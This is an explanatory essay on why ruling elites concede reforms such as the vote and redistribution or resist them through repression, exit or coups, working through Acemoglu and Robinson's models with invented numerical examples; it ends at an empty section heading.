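# Elite self-interest and the choice between concession and resistance

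## The choice between conceding and resisting

In most societies, a small group holds most of the wealth or political power and would lose from redistribution. Political economists call this group the elite, or the incumbents. Its members can often refuse reform because they control the government and the army or can afford to fight a measure for years. Even so, elites have repeatedly accepted reforms that left them with less money and control.

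Britain is the standard example of concession. A Parliament of wealthy men extended the vote to more people in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and heavier taxation followed. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) put British taxes at 8.12 percent of national product in 1867 and 18.8 percent by 1927. They argue that the elite extended the vote, even though democracy was likely to bring taxes of this kind, because it feared a revolution in which it would lose everything.

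Elites have also chosen force or waited. People who own new technology face this choice now. Hanauer (2014), an early investor in Amazon, warned his fellow rich in *The Pitchforks Are Coming... For Us Plutocrats* that rising inequality would end in an uprising or a police state. He later joined 100 millionaires in an open letter that described the choice as "taxes or pitchforks". Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) quote that letter in *Automation and Repression*, which studies how owners of capital might respond if machines displace workers and the workers revolt. They also note that many wealthy Americans have built fortified bunkers and that many technology entrepreneurs support a universal basic income.

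### The options and their costs

Doing nothing costs nothing today. It leaves the chance of a revolution where it was, and leaves the elite exposed if that chance grows.

A concession is anything the elite gives up to reduce opposition. The simplest is a transfer of money, through taxes that pay for benefits or through higher wages. Its cost depends on how discontented people are. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, redistribution costs more when larger transfers are needed to keep workers from revolting. The elite can also stop a transfer easily, which appeals to them but worries everyone else.

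The elite gives up more by sharing political power, since it loses control over future taxes as well as some of its present income. Sharing power is also much harder to undo, because once new voters have their own parties and unions, the elite would have to fight to take the vote away. Voting rights can therefore serve as a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise difficult or impossible to withdraw. An irrevocable transfer of shares to the public would be another.

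A rich person can also finance a campaign, research group or movement that seeks reform. This usually costs far less than the reform itself would, and the donor keeps some influence over which reforms are considered. Hanauer did something similar. He stayed out of campaign finance, by his account, and promoted an economic argument for a 15-dollar minimum wage, which Seattle adopted about a year later. He also credits a union organiser who had called fast-food workers out on strike, so his essay is weak evidence of what his own advocacy achieved. When militants and moderates press for the same cause, the militants' activity may change how much support the moderates receive. This is called the radical flank effect, and donors are one possible channel for it.

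Resistance covers any attempt to keep what a concession would give up, whether by repression, political spending or exit. Repression uses force, surveillance or legal punishment to defeat revolt or make it riskier. Governments pay much of its cost before anyone protests, because they need security forces trained and willing to act against citizens. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore treat the cost of repression as a fixed share of output. Political spending pays for lobbying, advertising and candidates who will block a measure. It can defeat a tax without reducing the anger that led people to demand it.

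Exit means moving oneself or one's assets out of reach of a tax or a government. Unlike the other options, exit may leave revolution as likely as before, but it reduces the loss to the person who has left. It is easier for people who hold bank deposits than for landowners, who cannot move their land. People must also leave in time, and Hanauer told his readers that unrest spreads too fast for them to reach the airport and fly to New Zealand.

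Concession and repression are both ways to satisfy the revolution constraint, the condition that the public must expect at least as much from the existing order as from a revolution. Transfers and votes raise what people can expect if they stay quiet, while repression lowers what they can expect if they rise. In the fullest version of the theory described in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), a review of the research behind that year's prize, the elite can democratise, redistribute or repress. Real governments mix these responses. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the Brazilian state met the land protests of the mid-1990s with some repression and some redistribution.

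### The rule and a worked example

The usual way to compare such options is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states the rule: multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by the probability that the act leads to it, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. Suppose for the moment that the elite cares only about its wealth, *W*, and that a revolution takes all of it. If an option costs *c* and leaves a probability *p* of revolution, its expected value is

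(1 − *p*) × (*W* − *c*).

In their 2000 model, Acemoglu and Robinson also assume, for simplicity, that a revolution leaves the rich with nothing.

The figures below, including elite wealth of 100, are invented only to show how the comparison works. The last column is used in the discussion of risk that follows.

| Option | Cost | Remaining chance of revolution | Expected wealth | Expected utility (square root of wealth) |
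|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10% | 90.0 | 9.000 |
| Concede | 6 | 2% | 92.1 | 9.501 |
| Repress | 4 | 5% | 91.2 | 9.308 |
| Repress, more effectively | 4 | 3% | 93.1 | 9.504 |

If repression leaves a 5 percent risk, the elite should concede, even though concession costs 50 percent more than repression. If the risk is only 3 percent, it should repress. The break-even point is about 4 percent. A change of two percentage points in the reliability of the police therefore reverses the decision, even if the elite's concern for the poor stays the same.

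The initial risk matters as much. The elite in the example would give up at most about 8.2 to reduce the risk from 10 percent to 2 percent. If the risk had started below about 7.9 percent, doing nothing would have been better for them than conceding 6. Fear can therefore explain reform only where it is great enough to justify the concession and where using force would not serve the elite better.

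The elite can only estimate the chance of a revolution. If it puts the initial risk somewhere between 5 and 15 percent, doing nothing is worth between 85 and 95, and the concession, worth 92.1, falls inside that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts such imprecise probabilities among the major challenges to expected utility theory. Hanauer reports that other very rich people have told him his warning is mad. Two billionaires with the same wholly selfish aims could take opposite sides in a tax campaign only because they disagree about *p*.

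### Risk aversion

Expected wealth is a poor measure of what is at stake if the last million matters less to its owner than the first. Daniel Bernoulli made this argument about money in 1738. He thought it made sense for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, but not for a pauper, who would be staking all he had. Wealth makes people more willing to take ordinary gambles, but a rich man who could lose everything in a revolution is in the same position as the pauper.

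Economists express this with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as wealth grows. The last column of the table uses a convenient one, the square root. Effective repression led the concession in expected wealth, 93.1 to 92.1, but its lead almost vanishes in square-root utility, at 9.504 to 9.501. Repression costs less but leaves a greater chance of total loss, which now weighs more heavily. A slightly more cautious elite, whose utility is the cube root of wealth, would choose the concession, with a utility of 4.456 against 4.441 for repression.

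Risk aversion raises what the elite will pay for any given cut in risk, whether it comes from concessions or an army. With square-root utility, the most the elite would pay to cut the risk from 10 to 2 percent rises from 8.2 to about 15.7. Risk aversion favours concession in this example only because concession leaves less risk than resistance does. Members of an elite may also lose their lives in a revolution, which would strengthen the effect because no remaining wealth could make up for that loss.

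### Belief, unity and motive

The concession in the table reduces the risk to 2 percent only if the public expects it to last. The public often has reason to doubt a promise of future transfers, because the elite will gain by breaking it once the threat has passed. This is the commitment problem. If the public's doubt meant that the same payment of 6 reduced the risk only to 7 percent, the concession would be worth 87.4, less than doing nothing. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) argue in *Democratization or Repression?* that a limited concession can also look like weakness and encourage the revolt it was meant to prevent.

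The calculation also treats the elite as a single decision-maker. In their 2000 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by assuming that all its members have identical preferences. Actual elites are made up of rival firms, families and parties, and each member has a reason to free ride, that is, to benefit from something without contributing to it. Hanauer wrote that Walmart would not and should not raise wages above its competitors', and that the law should compel all retailers to raise them together. In the 2026 model of automation, the same problem arises even before anyone considers a concession. Each firm that replaces workers with machines raises the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital, and lowers the labour share, the part that goes to workers. This makes revolt more likely, but each firm ignores the effect because its own contribution is so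 small. Firms therefore automate more than capitalists as a group would want.

Expected utility theory cannot settle whether the elite is acting from self-interest, because it does not require selfish preferences. A person who would rather give money away than spend it on dinners may also be maximising utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by the economist Amartya Sen to separate narrow self-interest from the satisfaction a person gets through sympathy for others, and both of these from commitments that may run against self-interest even in the broad sense that includes sympathy. Without some such distinction, every gift and every refusal could be explained by saying that the rich did what they preferred. The narrower claim worth testing is that members of an elite concede because they expect to keep more wealth, power or safety by doing so.

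Hanauer's essay illustrates how hard the test is. He appeals to the self-interest of the rich by telling them that reform will save their lives and make them richer, since well-paid workers are better customers. He also tells them that they owe their position largely to luck, which is closer to a fairness argument. But he says that fairness arguments lose in American politics and growth arguments win. A writer who believes that may lead with self-interest because it persuades his audience, whatever his own motive.

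### Evidence about motive

Formal models show what a self-interested elite would do under stated conditions, but they cannot show that any particular elite was self-interested. They help identify an elite's motives mainly when they predict something that a rival explanation does not, such as the timing of concessions or which groups receive them.

Historians can compare such predictions with dates, letters and debates. Acemoglu and Robinson compare the fear of revolution with three other explanations for why European elites widened the vote: a change in social values, competition between parties for new voters, and pressure from a middle class that wanted allies. They argue that the timing doesn't fit the first. Enlightenment ideas had circulated throughout Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet the Swedish and German elites acted long after the British and French, and the timing of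 reforms matches industrialisation, inequality and unrest more closely than the spread of ideas. They accept that values probably explain votes for women in Britain, where they see no serious threat of revolution and little redistribution at stake. The argument is sensible, though it depends on the historian's judgement of how threatening each moment was. Statements from the time also need careful reading, since a minister who wanted reform on principle had good reason to frighten his colleagues with talk of revolt.

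Statistical studies can cover far more cases and test whether concessions are more likely after unrest. If they are, that is consistent with elites conceding out of fear, but protest can also persuade or shame a government, and governments make mistakes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences discusses a study by the political scientist Daniel Treisman of 270 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015. Popular mobilisation preceded 75 to 84 percent of them, which is consistent with the theory. Yet Treisman judged that only about a third were deliberate choices by the elite, and that most of the rest resulted from its mistakes. The Academy objects that he defined mistakes very broadly, including cases in which rulers could merely have been better informed. This objection has force, because an elite that misjudges the risk and loses power may still have been trying to protect itself.

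Records of donations and political spending show whom a rich person actually paid, how much and when. A researcher can use them to check whether gifts rose after unrest and whether a donor who praised reform in public also paid to stop it. But the records seldom include the reason for a gift, so a researcher often cannot tell from them whether a donor feared revolt or felt guilty.

Surveys and experiments come closest to isolating the motive. A researcher can tell a randomly chosen half of a group of wealthy people about the danger of unrest, tell the other half nothing, and attribute any difference in their support for a tax to that information. But such studies usually measure answers on a form, where people can agree to a tax without having to pay it.

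## Models in which voting rights succeed where transfers fail

An elite that raises taxes to pay for benefits may lose as much income this year as it would under a democracy. In their 2000 model, Acemoglu and Robinson use the commitment problem to explain why the public might still revolt against that elite, yet accept a democracy that pays the same benefits.

### How the model works

The population consists of a poor majority, a share λ of the total, and a rich elite. Each poor person owns capital *h*, each rich person owns more, and the average is *H*. Capital includes land, skills and machinery. A unit of capital earns *A* in the market, or a smaller amount, *B*, if its owner uses it at home, where the state cannot tax the earnings.

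Everyone pays the same tax rate and receives the same transfer, so taxes move income from the rich to the poor. At a tax rate τ, a unit of capital in the market earns (1 − τ)*A* after tax. If τ exceeds (*A* − *B*)/*A*, capital earns more at home, so owners take it out of the market and revenue falls to zero. Even the poor would therefore not vote for a rate higher than this.

Each period follows the same order:

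1. Everyone learns whether the poor are able to revolt. They are able to with probability *q*, whatever happened in the period before.
2. The elite either extends the vote to everyone or keeps power and sets the tax rate itself.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they don't revolt and they have the vote, they set the tax rate.
4. People decide where to use their capital, and receive their incomes.

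A revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. The poor share the fraction µ that survives, so each receives µ*AH*/λ in every later period, and the rich receive nothing. In quiet periods µ is zero, perhaps because the poor are disorganised, so nobody revolts.

Democracy is permanent once granted. Most voters are poor, so they choose the highest workable tax rate. A poor person then keeps *Bh* of their own earnings and receives (*A* − *B*)*H* as a transfer.

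In an invented example, *A* is 1, *B* is 0.6 and λ is 0.8, and a poor person owns 1 unit of capital while a rich person owns 16. These values make *H* 4 and the tax ceiling 40 percent. If a revolution would leave 40 percent of the economy intact, incomes per period are as follows.

| Outcome | Poor person | Rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Elite rule without transfers | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| Elite rule, in a period with the largest transfers | 2.2 | 11.2 |
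| Democracy | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Revolution | 2.0 | 0 |

A rich person would lose 30 percent of their income under democracy and all of it in a revolution. The poor would be better off after a revolution than under elite rule without transfers, but slightly better off still under democracy, because it destroys nothing. The largest transfers would give a poor person exactly as much as democracy would, but only while the elite keeps paying them.

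### Why the transfers stop

Suppose the poor can revolt, and the elite offers the 40 percent tax without the vote. If the poor can still revolt next period, the elite will pay the tax again. If they can't, the elite will cut the tax to zero, and the income of the poor will fall back to 1.0. The poor foresee this and know that they may not get another chance to revolt for some time, so they compare a revolution now with transfers they will receive only in periods when they can revolt.

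To value those transfers, let *V* be what a poor person can expect, in total, from a threatening period onwards. Future income counts for less than present income, by a discount factor δ per period. The value from a quiet period onwards is lower than *V* by exactly one net transfer, (*A* − *B*)(*H* − *h*), because the two periods differ in nothing else and lead to the same future. This gives

*V* = *Bh* + (*A* − *B*)*H* + δ[*V* − (1 − *q*)(*A* − *B*)(*H* − *h*)].

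Multiplying *V* by (1 − δ) turns it into a steady income per period that would be worth the same:

*Bh* + (*A* − *B*)*H* − δ(1 − *q*)(*A* − *B*)(*H* − *h*).

The part before the minus sign is a poor person's income under democracy, and the part after it is the loss they expect from future periods with no threat, when the elite pays nothing. If the threat were permanent, *q* would be 1, the loss would be zero, and transfers would be as good as the vote.

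The elite can prevent a revolution with transfers only if this amount is at least µ*AH*/λ. Setting the two equal gives the threshold:

*q*\* = 1 − [*Bh* + (*A* − *B*)*H* − µ*AH*/λ] / [δ(*A* − *B*)(*H* − *h*)].

With δ at 0.9, the largest possible transfers in the example are worth 2.2 − 1.08(1 − *q*) a period to the poor, and revolution is worth 2.0. Transfers therefore prevent revolution only if *q* is above *q*\*, which is about 0.81, meaning that the poor can threaten the elite in more than four periods out of five. If they can do so in only half of all periods, the transfers are worth 1.66, and the poor revolt.

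Greater inequality raises the threshold. If the same total capital in the example were divided more equally, with 1.5 units for each poor person and 14 for each rich person, *q*\* would fall to about 0.44. If each poor person owned less than two-thirds of a unit, even democracy would be worth less than 2.0, and no concession could prevent a revolution.

Wider access to untaxed income has a similar effect. If *B* rose from 0.6 to 0.7, the tax ceiling would fall to 30 percent and the poor would receive only 1.9 under democracy. Easier tax avoidance therefore limits what the rich can offer when they are in danger, even though they might otherwise welcome it.

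Acemoglu and Robinson extend the model to an economy in which the rich invest and the poor cannot afford to. Inequality then grows until a threat arrives. The elite can meet an early threat with transfers but may have to meet a later one by extending the vote. If early transfers are large enough for the poor to start investing, inequality stops growing and the elite can put off democracy for a long time. They suggest this happened in Taiwan and in South Korea, which redistributed half its farmland in 1949.

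### What a believable promise would be worth

The elite in the example would be better off if they could make a binding promise of transfers. Transfers worth 2.0 a period would be enough to prevent a revolution, and would leave each rich person with 12.0, compared with 11.2 under democracy. Because nobody can trust the elite to keep such a promise, the poor get democracy instead, which gives them an extra 0.2.

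The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates the same point with a one-period model in which the elite extracts income from the masses when it can. If the elite cannot make binding promises, it democratises when revolution is a real threat. If it can, the two sides strike a bargain that avoids the damage of a revolution and split the gain, so the elite never democratises. Suppose the masses are 80 percent of the population and a revolution would leave 40 percent of income. An equal split then gives each of them about 78 percent of what they would have received under democracy. This is much more than they would get in a revolution, but less than they would have got if the elite had been unable to make binding promises.

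A reputation for paying might take the place of a binding promise. The main result in the 2000 paper excludes this possibility because it covers only strategies that depend on current conditions (Markov perfect equilibria). In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson drop the restriction. The elite can then pay something in quiet periods too, knowing that the poor will punish it at the next opportunity if it stops. This lowers the threshold (from 0.81 to about 0.44 in the example), but below the new threshold the elite still has to extend the vote.

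Reputation achieves no more than this because an elite that breaks its promise can still grant the vote when the next threat comes, and so lose 30 percent of its income instead of everything. The MIT lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (Acemoglu 2026) also analyse a version in which the elite cannot extend the vote and would face a revolution instead. In the example, the promise is then believable at any *q* above about 0.04, because the elite no longer has a milder outcome to fall back on.

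*Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) offers a solution in which the elite keeps its power to decide. In the model, the elite wants outsiders to invest, but they hold back because they expect it to seize the proceeds, so it admits some of them to its ranks. A larger elite has to divide anything it seizes among more people, which makes seizure less attractive than providing public goods. The elite admits only as many outsiders as it needs to bring about this change.

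In the 2000 model, any arrangement that put a poor person permanently in charge of the tax rate would have the same effect as elections. Acemoglu and Robinson mention other institutions that may work as commitment devices, including constitutional limits, ties to international bodies and social security entitlements, which are harder to cut in most countries than other redistributive programmes.

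### Why frequent threats make the vote less likely

Counterintuitively, the model predicts that a well-organised public, able to threaten the elite often, is less likely to win the vote than one that rarely can. If the threat returns often, the elite will have to keep making transfers, so the public can believe in them and the elite can keep power. A public that rarely gets the chance to revolt cannot rely on future transfers, and will accept only a permanent concession, such as the vote.

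Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany built a welfare state in the nineteenth century without extending the vote, while Britain and France extended it. Germany had the most developed socialist party of the time, and the British and French labour movements were weaker, so a simple theory of fear would predict the opposite.

The comparison is less convincing as a test. A strong socialist party might make threats more frequent, which raises *q*, but it might also make a revolution more rewarding, which raises µ. These changes work against each other, and which effect was larger cannot be inferred from the party's size. In the example, increasing µ from 0.40 to 0.43 raises the threshold from 0.81 to about 0.95, so an elite facing a threat in nine periods out of ten would have to switch from transfers to the vote. The comparison also concerns effective political power more than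 the legal right to vote, because Germany gave all men over 25 the vote after 1870, but landlords controlled rural voting and parliament could not appoint ministers.

### The 2018 correction

In June 2018 Acemoglu and Robinson issued a correction concerning the paper's Proposition 1, the claim that the elite extends the vote when *q* is below *q*\* and relies on transfers when *q* is above it. The result in Acemoglu's 2026 slides has an additional middle range, in which the elite extends the vote only some of the time and revolutions sometimes happen.

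The original calculation of *q*\* assumes that if the elite refuses the poor the vote today, it will also answer every later threat with transfers. This conflicts with Proposition 1, in which the elite grants the vote at the next threat if *q* is below *q*\*. If the poor expect this, they may prefer to accept transfers now and wait for the vote. The elite then has a reason to delay, since each delay saves it money.

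In the example, the poor prefer waiting for the vote to revolting if *q* is above about 0.31. Yet the elite cannot delay every time, because the poor would revolt at any *q* below 0.81 if they expected only transfers. Between those values, there is no equilibrium in which the elite always grants the vote or always refuses it. The elite must grant it often enough to make waiting worthwhile, and the poor must revolt after a refusal often enough to make refusing risky. The table shows this for the example.

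| Chance of a threat in each period (*q*) | Chance that the elite grants the vote when threatened | Chance of revolution after a refusal | Chance that elite rule ends in revolution, not democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.31 | 100% | none | none |
| 0.4 | 62% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 2% | 13% |
| Above 0.81 | 0% | none | elite rule continues |

The prediction about frequent threats still holds, but in a weaker form. As threats become more common, the elite becomes gradually less likely to extend the vote, rather than changing policy at a single point. Two countries with the same *q* could therefore have different histories by chance.

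The correction also means that historians cannot treat a revolution as proof that the elite miscalculated. In the original result, under the paper's assumptions, the elite always concedes enough to prevent a revolution. In the corrected result, an elite in the middle range may understand its position, refuse the vote, and still be overthrown. Refusing is a reasonable gamble in that range because it usually succeeds.

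### How much depends on the assumptions

In a later book on democracy and dictatorship, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) admit that they simplify "rather brutally and heroically". Some of the simplifications in the 2000 model affect only the numbers, while others affect the conclusion.

The argument does not depend much on the assumption that revolutions always succeed. Suppose a revolt in the example succeeded only half the time, and a failed one left the poor with their present income of 1.0. Their expected income from revolting would be 1.5 a period, and *q*\* would fall from 0.81 to about 0.35. The elite could rely on transfers in many more cases, but the reasoning would be the same. This holds only if both sides agree on the odds, because an elite that underestimates the public's chance of success may offer too little.

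A stronger assumption is that each side acts as one player. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid free riding among the poor by supposing that revolutionaries can deny a share of the proceeds to anyone who didn't take part. That is plausible for land that the revolutionaries hand out themselves, but less so for better laws or public services, which benefit people whether or not they took part. A poor person may also stay at home because they expect others to. Acemoglu and Robinson mention this problem but set it aside. If revolts are hard to organise for these reasons, the elite has less to fear than µ and *q* suggest.

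The rich all pay the same tax rate, so none of them can free ride on the taxes of the others. But they can free ride once they begin to invest. The elite might do better as a group by investing less, since growing inequality brings the threat of revolution closer, but each member decides alone how much to save.

The conclusion depends most on the assumption that nobody can take the vote away. In the example, democracy is worth only 0.2 more per period to the poor than revolution. They would reject the vote and revolt if the chance of a coup that permanently returned them to an income of 1.0 exceeded about 2.2 percent per period. They would accept a higher risk if they could threaten the elite again after a coup, but a vote the elite can easily withdraw has the same weakness as a transfer.

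Acemoglu and Robinson rely on the new voters' parties to make the vote hard to withdraw, but France, one of their own cases, fits this argument poorly. It introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup in 1851. Their later model, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, allows the rich to overthrow democracy. In that model, very unequal societies are less likely to keep democracy, because it costs the rich more there, and they may swing between elections and elite rule. Acemoglu and Robinson point to many Latin American coups aimed specifically at reducing redistribution. Inequality therefore makes the vote more necessary as a concession but also less reliable.

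The 2000 model also treats the vote as all or nothing. Extending it to a minority of the poor has no value as a commitment in the model, because the elite would still win every election. Yet Britain's 1832 reform, one of the paper's main cases, produced an electorate of 813,000 and left some 23 million people without a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reform. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem by treating democratisation as a matter of degree. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, also disputes Acemoglu and Robinson's reading of 1832, arguing that they misinterpret the statements by the prime minister, Earl Grey, that they cite in support.

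Finally, the vote protects the poor only if it gives them real control over taxes. In his slides, Acemoglu describes a model in which a landowning elite can spend money on lobbying or other informal power, with or without democracy. Voting rights give citizens an advantage, so each landowner spends more in a democracy. In the basic version, the extra spending exactly cancels the advantage, and the elite is as likely to get its preferred labour laws after democratisation as before. But if spending buys less influence in a democracy, citizens gain something from the vote.

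Evidence that Acemoglu cites from his work with Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson (2013) suggests that the effect of democratization falls between giving voters full control and changing nothing. Democracies collect more tax, but their effect on inequality appears much smaller, or absent. An elite that expected this would see less to lose in granting the vote than the 2000 model implies, but a public that expected it would have less reason to accept the vote in place of a revolution.

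## Models with repression and uncertain strength

In the 2000 model, the elite can pay the poor or give them the vote, but the elite has no police or army to use against them. An elite that can use force will extend the vote only if it would lose less by doing so than by repression. The public may also be unsure how well the elite could defend itself, and can infer something about this from an offer of reform.

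### Force when threats are rare

Acemoglu and Robinson added repression to the theory in their 2006 book. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) describes repression in that model as costly for the elite but always successful against the masses.

Under democracy the rich lose income in every period, while the elite needs to repress only when the poor can revolt. If repression costs a rich person a share *k* of income each time, the cost is equivalent to losing a share *k*[1 − δ(1 − *q*)] in every period.

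In the earlier example, democracy costs a rich person 30 percent of their income and δ is 0.9. Suppose repression costs 50 percent of that income in each period the elite uses it. Repression is cheaper than democracy if *q* is below about 0.56. Between 0.56 and 0.81, the elite extends the vote at least some of the time, and above 0.81 it relies on transfers.

Adding repression to the model overturns part of the 2000 result. In the 2000 model, a public that could rarely revolt was the most certain to win the vote, but such a public is also the cheapest to repress, because the elite rarely has to pay for force. This saving disappears if the elite must also pay its soldiers and police in quiet periods.

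### What the public learns from a concession

Suppose the public believes there is a 40 percent chance that the elite is weak. If the public revolts, it gains 10 against a weak elite and loses 8 against a strong one. The expected value of revolting is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8, so the public does not revolt.

The elite then offers a concession. The public expects weak elites to concede 80 percent of the time and strong elites 20 percent of the time. Out of 100 elites, 32 weak ones and 12 strong ones would concede, so the chance that this elite is weak rises to 32 in 44, or 73 percent. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence. The expected value of a revolt rises to about 5.1.

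To prevent a revolt, the concession must be worth more than 5.1 to the public. A concession worth 4 would provoke a revolt by people who would not have revolted if the elite had offered them nothing. A refusal instead lowers the value of a revolt to about −5.4, because only 8 of the 56 elites that refuse are weak.

All of this depends on weak elites conceding more often than strong ones. If both conceded equally often, the public would still put the chance of weakness at 40 percent, and even a small concession would be safe.

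### Why the elite may avoid partial concessions

In *Democratization or Repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson explain why weak and strong elites might behave differently. Their elite is one of three types. A tough elite can repress at no cost, a flexible elite can repress at some cost, and a weak elite cannot repress at all. The elite can repress, make a partial concession or grant full democracy, and the poor then decide whether to revolt. The partial concession in the model is giving the middle class the vote, but a welfare state that is hard to reverse would work the same way.

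To fit the example to this model, suppose that 48 of the 60 strong elites are tough and 12 are flexible. The partial concession is worth 4 to the poor and costs the rich 10 out of an income of 100. Full democracy is worth 12 to the poor and costs the rich 30. Repression costs a flexible elite 20, or 21 if it waits until a revolt has begun. The table shows how much the rich have left.

| Outcome | Tough elite | Flexible elite | Weak elite |
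|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | 100 | 80 | not possible |
| Partial concession, no revolt | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Partial concession, then revolt | 100 | 79 | 0 |
| Full democracy | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If the poor knew which type of elite they faced, they would not revolt. A tough elite would repress and a flexible one would make the partial concession. A weak elite would have to grant full democracy, because the poor would gain 10 by overthrowing it and only 4 from the partial concession.

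If the poor don't know how strong the elite is, the model has two equilibria. In the first, they treat any partial concession as a sign of weakness and would revolt in response. A flexible elite therefore represses and keeps 80, although it would have preferred to concede and keep 90. If repression cost 35 instead of 20, it would leave the elite only 65, so the elite would grant full democracy instead. Acemoglu and Robinson compare this choice between repression and full democracy with Machiavelli's advice that a ruler should either crush people or pamper them. The poor's ignorance always hurts a flexible elite, but it can help the poor themselves, who receive 12 instead of 4 when repression costs 35.

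In the second equilibrium, flexible elites make the partial concession and weak elites sometimes imitate them. In the example, weak elites do so 60 percent of the time, which leaves the poor indifferent between accepting and revolting. The poor revolt after 22 percent of concessions, just often enough to stop weak elites from bluffing every time. About 5 percent of all cases end in a successful revolution, and none would if the poor knew the elite's type.

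The model does not determine which equilibrium a society will reach. In the first equilibrium, nobody makes a partial concession, so the public never gets to test its belief about what one means. The usual tests for unreasonable beliefs do not rule out this equilibrium, because a weak elite would gain even more than a flexible one from a concession that the public accepted.

Partial concessions can be safe under other conditions. In the example, a concession worth more than about 5.9 would satisfy the poor even if every weak elite offered it. One worth 4 would satisfy them if flexible elites were at least half as common as weak ones, because the poor would have less reason to take an offer as a sign of weakness. A flexible elite would also gain from proving its strength before making an offer.

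Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the argument with Argentina. After a series of uprisings, its landed elite introduced full democracy in 1912, although it might have admitted only the middle classes, whose leaders ran the main opposition party. Western European elites had responded to similar unrest with gradual reform. But in the model, a weak elite grants full democracy even if everyone knows it is weak. Argentina is therefore evidence for signalling only if its elite could have kept power by force.

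Acemoglu and Robinson's French example has a different problem. Tocqueville thought that Louis XVI exposed his regime's weakness by calling the Estates-General, a national assembly, in January 1789. But they also quote the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who observed that the summons led every peasant community to discuss its grievances together. These discussions would have made revolt easier to organise even if the peasants had learned nothing about the king's strength. It is also unclear what the concession changed in their two other cases, the Shah's response to unrest in 1978 and the Kerensky government of 1917.

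### Inequality and mobile capital

Greater inequality makes repression more likely in this model, because poorer voters want higher taxes and democracy therefore costs the rich more. If the cost of democracy in the example rose from 30 to 40, a flexible elite that could repress at a cost of 35 would switch from full democracy to force. It would also switch if democracy still cost 30 but the cost of force fell from 35 to 25.

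Inequality also makes the second equilibrium more violent. If the elite would lose 40 under democracy, a weak elite gains more by making a partial concession to appear strong. To discourage this bluff, the poor have to revolt after 33 percent of such concessions instead of 22 percent.

The political scientist Carles Boix argued in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) that owners of capital have less to fear from elections when they can easily move it abroad, because voters who know that high taxes will drive capital away will choose lower ones. Landowners lack this protection because they cannot move their land. Acemoglu and Robinson reach a similar conclusion about natural resources in *A Theory of Political Transitions*. Where taxes do little economic damage, voters set them higher, and democracy is harder to sustain.

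The 2000 model allows a rough calculation if capital used at home by its owners stands in for capital moved abroad. When untaxed capital earns 0.7 instead of 0.6, democracy costs a rich person 22.5 percent of their income instead of 30 percent. If repression still costs 50 percent each time, the elite prefers it to democracy only when *q* is below 0.39, down from 0.56.

As the earlier example showed, the poor would then prefer a revolution to democracy, unless revolutionaries also found it harder to seize mobile capital. If revolutionaries could keep only 35 percent of the economy instead of 40 percent, a poor person would get 1.75 from a revolution and 1.9 from democracy. But owners who can move their wealth beyond the reach of revolutionaries also have less reason to prevent a revolution. Mobile capital therefore reduces both the elite's losses from making concessions and the danger of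 refusing them.

### Coups against democracy

An elite that gives up power may be able to take it back. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, a coup always succeeds but destroys part of that period's income. The rich are therefore most tempted to stage a coup during a recession, when they have less income to lose.

Suppose each rich person earns 100 in normal times and 70 in a recession, which happens in one period out of five. Democratic taxes, net of transfers, cost the rich 10 percent of their income. If they carry out a coup during a recession, they will pay no tax until the next recession, when the threat of revolution will force them to restore democracy. With δ at 0.9, the coup saves each of them 7 immediately and about 26 in future taxes, or 33 in all. If the coup destroys 40 percent of their current income, it costs each of them 28, so it is worth carrying out.

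Voters can prevent this coup by cutting the tax to just under 6 percent during the recession. Voters now have the commitment problem, because they would raise taxes again once the danger had passed and so cannot win the elite over by promising low taxes afterwards. If a coup destroyed less than about 30 percent of income, even abolishing the tax for the whole recession would not prevent it.

Voters who cannot prevent a coup have no reason to limit taxes, so they tax at the full rate until it happens. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why some Latin American populist governments redistributed heavily but did not last. In the model, more frequent recessions make democracy safer because voters have to keep taxes low more often, so the elite expects to pay less in total.

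The possibility of a coup changes how inequality affects redistribution. As inequality rises from a low level, voters demand and get higher taxes. At a higher level, they have to cut taxes in recessions to avoid a coup, and beyond a certain point the elite overthrows democracy and stops paying. Societies with moderate inequality therefore redistribute more than very equal or very unequal ones.

Land reform or better schooling could make democracy safer, because a lasting reduction in inequality leaves less for taxes to redistribute. But the elite may stage a coup before the reform is complete, while they can still prevent it. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as cases where the prospect of radical reform may have encouraged the elite to act.

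Fearon and Francois (2026) model whether a constitution can protect the old elite in place of a coup, and they illustrate the model with Myanmar. They argue that formal vetoes are not enough. Members of the elite need actual control over sources of income that the opposition cannot take from them by changing the law. Such control makes them more willing to hold elections, but it also means they have conceded less than the elections suggest.

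### When a stronger opposition gets less

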